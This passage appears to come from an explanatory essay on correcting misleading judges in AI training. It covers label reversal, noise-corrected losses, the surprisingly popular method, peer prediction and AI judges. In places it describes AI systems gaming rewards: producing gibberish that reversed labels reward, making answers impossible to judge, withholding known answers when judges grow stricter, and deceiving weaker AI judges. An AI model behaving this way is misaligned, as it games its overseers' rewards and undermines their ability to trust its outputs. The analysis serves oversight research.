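Such a test can show that a judge is reversed on some questions, but not how often those questions arise, because somebody chose them for being misleading. Koriat similarly warns that confidence looks like a good guide to accuracy only when people get most of the sampled questions right. For training, the relevant questions are those in the induced distribution. Developers can sample it by testing judges on a trained system's outputs, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did, but only on tasks where someone can find the right answer. For the remaining tasks, they have to assume that J has the same sign as on the tasks they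 could check.

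## How can judgements that point the wrong way be corrected?

The obvious remedy for a judge with a negative J is to count every approval as a rejection and vice versa. This works well if the judge's verdicts point the wrong way on every kind of question, but does great harm if only some questions mislead the judge. Most of the alternatives either get more information from the same judges or change the judges' task.

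### Reversing the labels

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, score annotators by the square of J, because reversing an annotator's verdicts can turn a J of −0.40 into +0.40. They want to remove annotators with a J near zero, who cost money and add no information. Their algorithm starts from the average verdict on each item, so it has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method if most of the panel is reversed. It also assumes an annotator's error rates are the same for every item.

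Removing annotators because they give unusual labels is riskier, since on a misleading question the honest people who disagree with the majority are right. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that most careless annotators produce much the same mix of labels as good ones, and that such filters often remove honest people who disagree.

The judges from the reward-model example show why it matters that error rates differ between items. They are right 90% of the time on the easy 80% of items and 30% of the time on the hard 20%. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a reward model that learns whichever verdict is more common on each kind of item.

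| What the developer does | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Right overall | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the labels alone | 90% | 30% | 78% | 80% |
| Reverses every label | 10% | 70% | 22% | 20% |
| Reverses labels on hard items only | 90% | 70% | 86% | 100% |

Reversing every judgement corrects most labels on the hard items but makes most labels wrong on the easy items, which are four times as common. Reversing only the judgements on hard items raises label accuracy by just 8 points, but the labels are then right more often than wrong on both kinds of item, which is enough for this reward model.

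To gain from reversing labels, the developer must identify the hard items fairly accurately. Suppose a program flags 16 of the 20 hard items and 8 of the 80 easy ones. Reversing the flagged labels gains 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 correct labels on the hard items and loses 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 on the easy ones, so the developer gains nothing overall. With these judges, reversal helps only if more than two-thirds of the flagged items are hard.

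### Training against reversed verdicts

Reversing the judges' verdicts can work on today's outputs but fail once a system trains on the reversed verdicts. On the hard items, the judges approve 30% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones. After the reversal, 70% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones earn a reward. The rewarded mistakes are the ones the judges reject, such as obvious blunders.

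Training on reversed labels favours blunders that judges reject and removes plausible mistakes. If only blunders remain, and all of them earn a reward along with 70% of correct outputs, the reversed labels have a J of 0.70 − 1.00 = −0.30. The judges' own verdicts then have a J of +0.30, so the developer would do better to stop reversing them. In the extreme case, the system can earn rewards by producing gibberish, because people reject it.

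The same selection makes hidden mistakes common when a system trains for approval, but here it favours mistakes anyone can see. This makes the effect easier to notice, but the developer still has to keep measuring J on the system's current outputs. The judges may also start judging differently, especially if they learn that the developer is reversing their verdicts.

### Weighting labels by J

Reversal alone treats a judge who is right 45% of the time like one who is right 5% of the time, although the second judge's verdicts contain far more information. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct for this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let *C* be the penalty for the model's prediction if the output is correct, and *W* the penalty if it is wrong. As before, ρ₁ is the share of correct outputs that judges reject and ρ₀ the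 share of wrong outputs they approve. The corrected penalties are:

after an approval: ((1 − ρ₀)*C* − ρ₁*W*) / J

after a rejection: ((1 − ρ₁)*W* − ρ₀*C*) / J

Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.40. An approval then counts as 1.5*C* − 0.5*W* and a rejection as 2*W* − *C*. The average penalty for a correct output is 0.8(1.5*C* − 0.5*W*) + 0.2(2*W* − *C*) = *C*, which is the penalty the correct label would have given.

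Natarajan and colleagues assume that J is positive, but the algebra also works when J is negative. For a judge who is right 30% of the time on both kinds of output, an approval counts as 1.75*W* − 0.75*C*. A rejection from a judge who is right 70% of the time on both kinds counts the same, so the formula reverses the labels by itself.

Dividing by J has a cost, because it magnifies random variation in the labels. Suppose a developer wants to know what share *q* of outputs is correct. The approval rate is ρ₀ + J*q*, so *q* = (approval rate − ρ₀)/J. With *n* labels, the standard error of the approval rate is at most 0.5/√*n*, and the standard error of *q* is that figure divided by the size of J. Halving J therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same precision. These are the numbers that guarantee a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points:

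| Size of J, positive or negative | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 380 |
| 0.40 | about 2,400 |
| 0.10 | about 38,000 |
| 0.02 | about 960,000 |

The same rule holds for training a model. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that is proportional to 1/J and typically also to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/J².

Using the formula also requires knowing the error rates. On artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods reached over 88% accuracy, with settings chosen by trying different values on held-out data. When real judges supply the labels, the held-out labels may contain the same systematic errors. A developer who thinks J is +0.10 when it is −0.10 will multiply misleading labels by ten.

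*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a training method that doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates. It rewards a model for matching the label on an item more often than it matches labels drawn at random from other items. If the judge's error rates are the same for every item, this excess agreement is J times what it would be with correct labels, so the same model scores best for any positive J. If J is negative, the method trains the model to predict the opposite of the correct labels.

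*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* extends the corrected loss to error rates that vary between items. For the judges in the table, J would be +0.80 on easy items and −0.40 on hard ones. But a developer who knew each item's error rates would already know which labels to reverse.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these corrections need information about J from outside the group of judges, usually from gold questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that instead asks each judge to answer the question and predict how many others will give each answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more common than the judges predicted.

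Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate this with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is about 86 miles further west. Suppose that 30% of people know this and expect only 15% of others to agree. The other 70% say east and expect 90% to agree, so they predict that 10% will say west. The average prediction for "west" is:

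0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

The actual figure is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it, although it lost the vote by a wide margin.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% of people say so. In the other, the real one, the capital is Harrisburg, but 60% still say Philadelphia because it is large and famous. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they treat their own opinion as a clue. If the two worlds start out equally likely, someone who says Philadelphia will predict that 78% of people say the same, and someone who doesn't will predict 66%. In the real world, the average prediction is that 73% will say Philadelphia, but only 60% do, so the method rejects that answer.

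They also prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always do this. In their example, two-thirds of people answer yes to each of two questions, with 67% confidence, and the rest answer no, with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Only people's predictions of how others will answer distinguish the two questions. On average, they expect 81% to answer yes to the first and 42% to the second. Such predictions are the kind of cue that Hertwig was looking for.

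In tests on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on US state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted that others' answers would split almost evenly, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

Some of the gains came from correcting response bias rather than reversals. When art professionals judged whether modern works had sold for more than $30,000, the average professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, and the panel's majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so each person leaned towards a low price, and majority voting made this bias worse. The surprisingly popular method reduced the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

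Results for forecasts are weaker. Rutchick and colleagues applied the method to American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games:

| Forecasts and group | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games, students who did best on a quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
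| 110 elections, people who did best on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 elections, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The differences are too small to show that either the method or the majority is better, although the method did slightly better in the three groups with tested knowledge. That fits the theory, which relies on a minority who know something that others don't.

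For AI oversight, the method seems best suited to hidden mistakes that a few reviewers can find. A reviewer who spots one will often expect the others to miss it. But if nobody spots the mistake, the predictions contain no useful information. Suppose 30% of reviewers reject the output for some irrelevant reason, and every reviewer expects 60% of the others to agree with them. The average prediction for rejection is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. Only 30% actually reject it, so approval is surprisingly popular and the method wrongly selects it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

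### Related methods for language models

The surprisingly popular method does badly with language models if statistics replace the models' predictions of what others will answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calculated these predictions from how often the models' answers had occurred together on many questions, instead of asking the models. In a simulation with four models that were right between 60% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the method was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. The researchers think language models have weaker shared biases than human crowds, so the method has less to correct. Another reason may be that the statistics don't include the knowledge of a person who has found an error and expects others to miss it.

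Their own methods use the same statistics to favour answers from models that seem more accurate, and they did better than majority voting on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers then tried 13,886 four-option questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these and their best method on 24.8%, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing. This raised J from −0.10 to about zero. The researchers used the right answers to select these questions, so the low scores don't show how often models share mistakes. The methods assume that every model is at least as good as random.

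Peer prediction is a family of methods that reward people for answers that help to predict other people's answers, so nobody has to know the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates this again after reading another participant's answer. The second participant scores:

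log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

An answer that raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50% scores log 2, or about 0.69, and one that lowers it to 12.5% scores −0.69. The theory is that honest, informative answers help the expert anticipate what others will write, including their mistakes.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model. Ratings from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. In another experiment, AI judges were worse than random at identifying deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size. That experiment measured how well the judges' scores predicted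 honesty, not how often the judges approved correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't give a value for J.

Only one of the four models that supplied training answers had instructions to deceive, so honest answers could usually predict one another. The theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not several who collude. They concern honesty, meaning that participants report what they believe. If all participants share a false belief, their honest answers will predict each other very well and earn high scores. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few such methods give good incentives without assumptions about how participants' information is related.

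*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) evaluates a worker without using other participants. It compares the worker's repeated attempts at the same task with attempts at new tasks, and scores how much information about the task the attempts preserve. It warns that agreement between attempts may not reflect information about the task. A worker with a firm false belief would also give the same answer every time.

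### Changing what the judge does

**Withholding the AI's answer.** Judges who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt it. An AI judge that had to answer first approved very few wrong answers in the small test described earlier. People in the 2025 experiments in *Confirmation bias* also gave an estimate first, but doing so didn't protect them from GPT-4's mistakes, probably because they knew little about the subjects.

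An initial verdict can still be useful as a warning if the developer records it. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 two-option questions, and a person who hasn't seen its answers is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 45 questions, and the AI is wrong on 15 of those (33%). It is wrong on only 10 of the 55 questions where they agree (18%), so the disagreements are the better place to look for its mistakes. If the person is right only 30% of the time, the agreements are the better place to look, because the AI is wrong in 44% of them and in 13% of the disagreements. Withholding the AI's answer keeps the judge's errors independent of the AI's, but it doesn't correct them.

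**AI-written critiques** can include objections that the judge would have missed. Critics helped some of the AI judges in the 2026 debate experiments, but in 2025, GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answers made no difference to people. Two-sided explanations did somewhat better.

How much critiques help a reversed judge depends on how often the judge acts on them. Suppose a judge approves 30% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, and a critic objects to 20% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones. If the judge rejects everything the critic objects to, approvals fall to 24% of correct outputs and 14% of wrong ones, so J rises from −0.40 to +0.10. If the judge accepts only half of the objections, approvals fall to 27% and 42%, and J is still −0.15. The judge has to accept 80% of the objections for J to reach zero. The critic's own J is +0.60, so the developer would do better to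 use the critic's verdicts and ignore the judge.

Judges could abstain on the items they are likely to get wrong. If the judges in the first table skipped all the hard items, 90% of their labels would be right, but the reward model would get no labels for those items. That is better than training it on wrong answers, though not as good as reversing the verdicts correctly.

Knowing when to abstain is difficult. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, keeping only the most confident post-debate verdicts raised accuracy but discarded most of the verdicts. The same rule would have kept the wrong verdicts on the synthetic faces and Koriat's misleading questions, where judges were more confident when they were wrong. A better rule might use features of the item, such as its subject, that were associated with errors on gold questions.

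Developers must also decide what reward an unjudged output earns. If it earns the average reward, a system whose answer would score below average can gain by making the answer impossible to judge. If it earns nothing, the system may avoid difficult questions. The models in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly learned to withhold answers they knew when their judges became stricter.

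Tests or real outcomes can replace human judgements, since they don't depend on what the judge believes. In the 2025 experiment on predicting which research ideas would work, a model trained on real results did much better than human experts. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 solver was also most accurate when trained on the correct answers.

Learning from known outcomes doesn't guarantee good predictions, though. In 2025, the Center for Open Science started a competition to predict whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In the first round, ten teams with data from earlier replications made predictions about 132 claims, and none beat the score of 0.25 that a forecaster earns by always saying 50%. Some may still have ranked the claims better than chance, because overconfidence can worsen this score even when the ranking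 is good. Replications are also slow, so a developer could check only a small sample of outputs this way.

### Relying on an AI judge

If people add nothing to an AI's judgement, a developer could leave them out. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested what people contribute when an AI advises them on whether someone is lying. Each of 373 participants read ten statements, half of them true, about events such as car accidents and hospital stays. A slider showed an AI's verdict and its confidence, and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The AI was fictitious. The experimenters generated its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group its figure.

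The study measures performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true statements a judge accepts against the share of lies the judge accepts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ratings, 0.5 for random ones and below 0.5 for ratings that tend to be higher for lies. For a judge who only says yes or no, AUC = (1 + J)/2.

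| AI's accuracy | AUC, AI alone | AUC, people advised by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

A yes-or-no judge with an AUC of 0.90 would have an informedness (J) of +0.80, and one with an AUC of 0.76 would have +0.52, so people lost about a third of the accurate AI's informedness. Their slight improvement over the weak AI could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues cite a similar result from 2021, in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time but accuracy fell back to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

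People lost accuracy mostly by softening the AI's accusations of lying. When the AI called a statement a lie, they moved the rating an average of 19 points towards truthful on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved the rating only 5 points the other way. Their ratings also differed more from the AI's when it was more confident. That may be partly an effect of the scale, because anyone who ignores the AI and answers near the middle will be furthest from its most extreme ratings. The AI's confidence was also unrelated to whether it was right, which would not be true of a well-designed system.

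These results favour relying on the AI alone, but only because the experimenters knew it was right 89% of the time. A developer can find out how accurate a real AI judge is only by testing it against known answers. If the test labels come from people, an AUC of 0.90 shows that the AI agrees with people, including on questions where people are usually wrong.

An AI judge trained on human verdicts can also be worse than the people it replaces. The reward model in the first row of the first table is worse than people on the hard items. People also become less useful for checking such a judge, because it tends to share their errors. Out of 100 items, that reward model makes 20 mistakes, all on hard items. People disagree with it on only 6 of the 20, so the other 14 go unnoticed. Suppose another AI was also right 80% of the time, but its errors were unrelated to people's. It would make 16 mistakes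 on easy items and 4 on hard ones. People would disagree with about 14 of the 16 and 1 of the 4, so only about 4 or 5 mistakes would go unnoticed.
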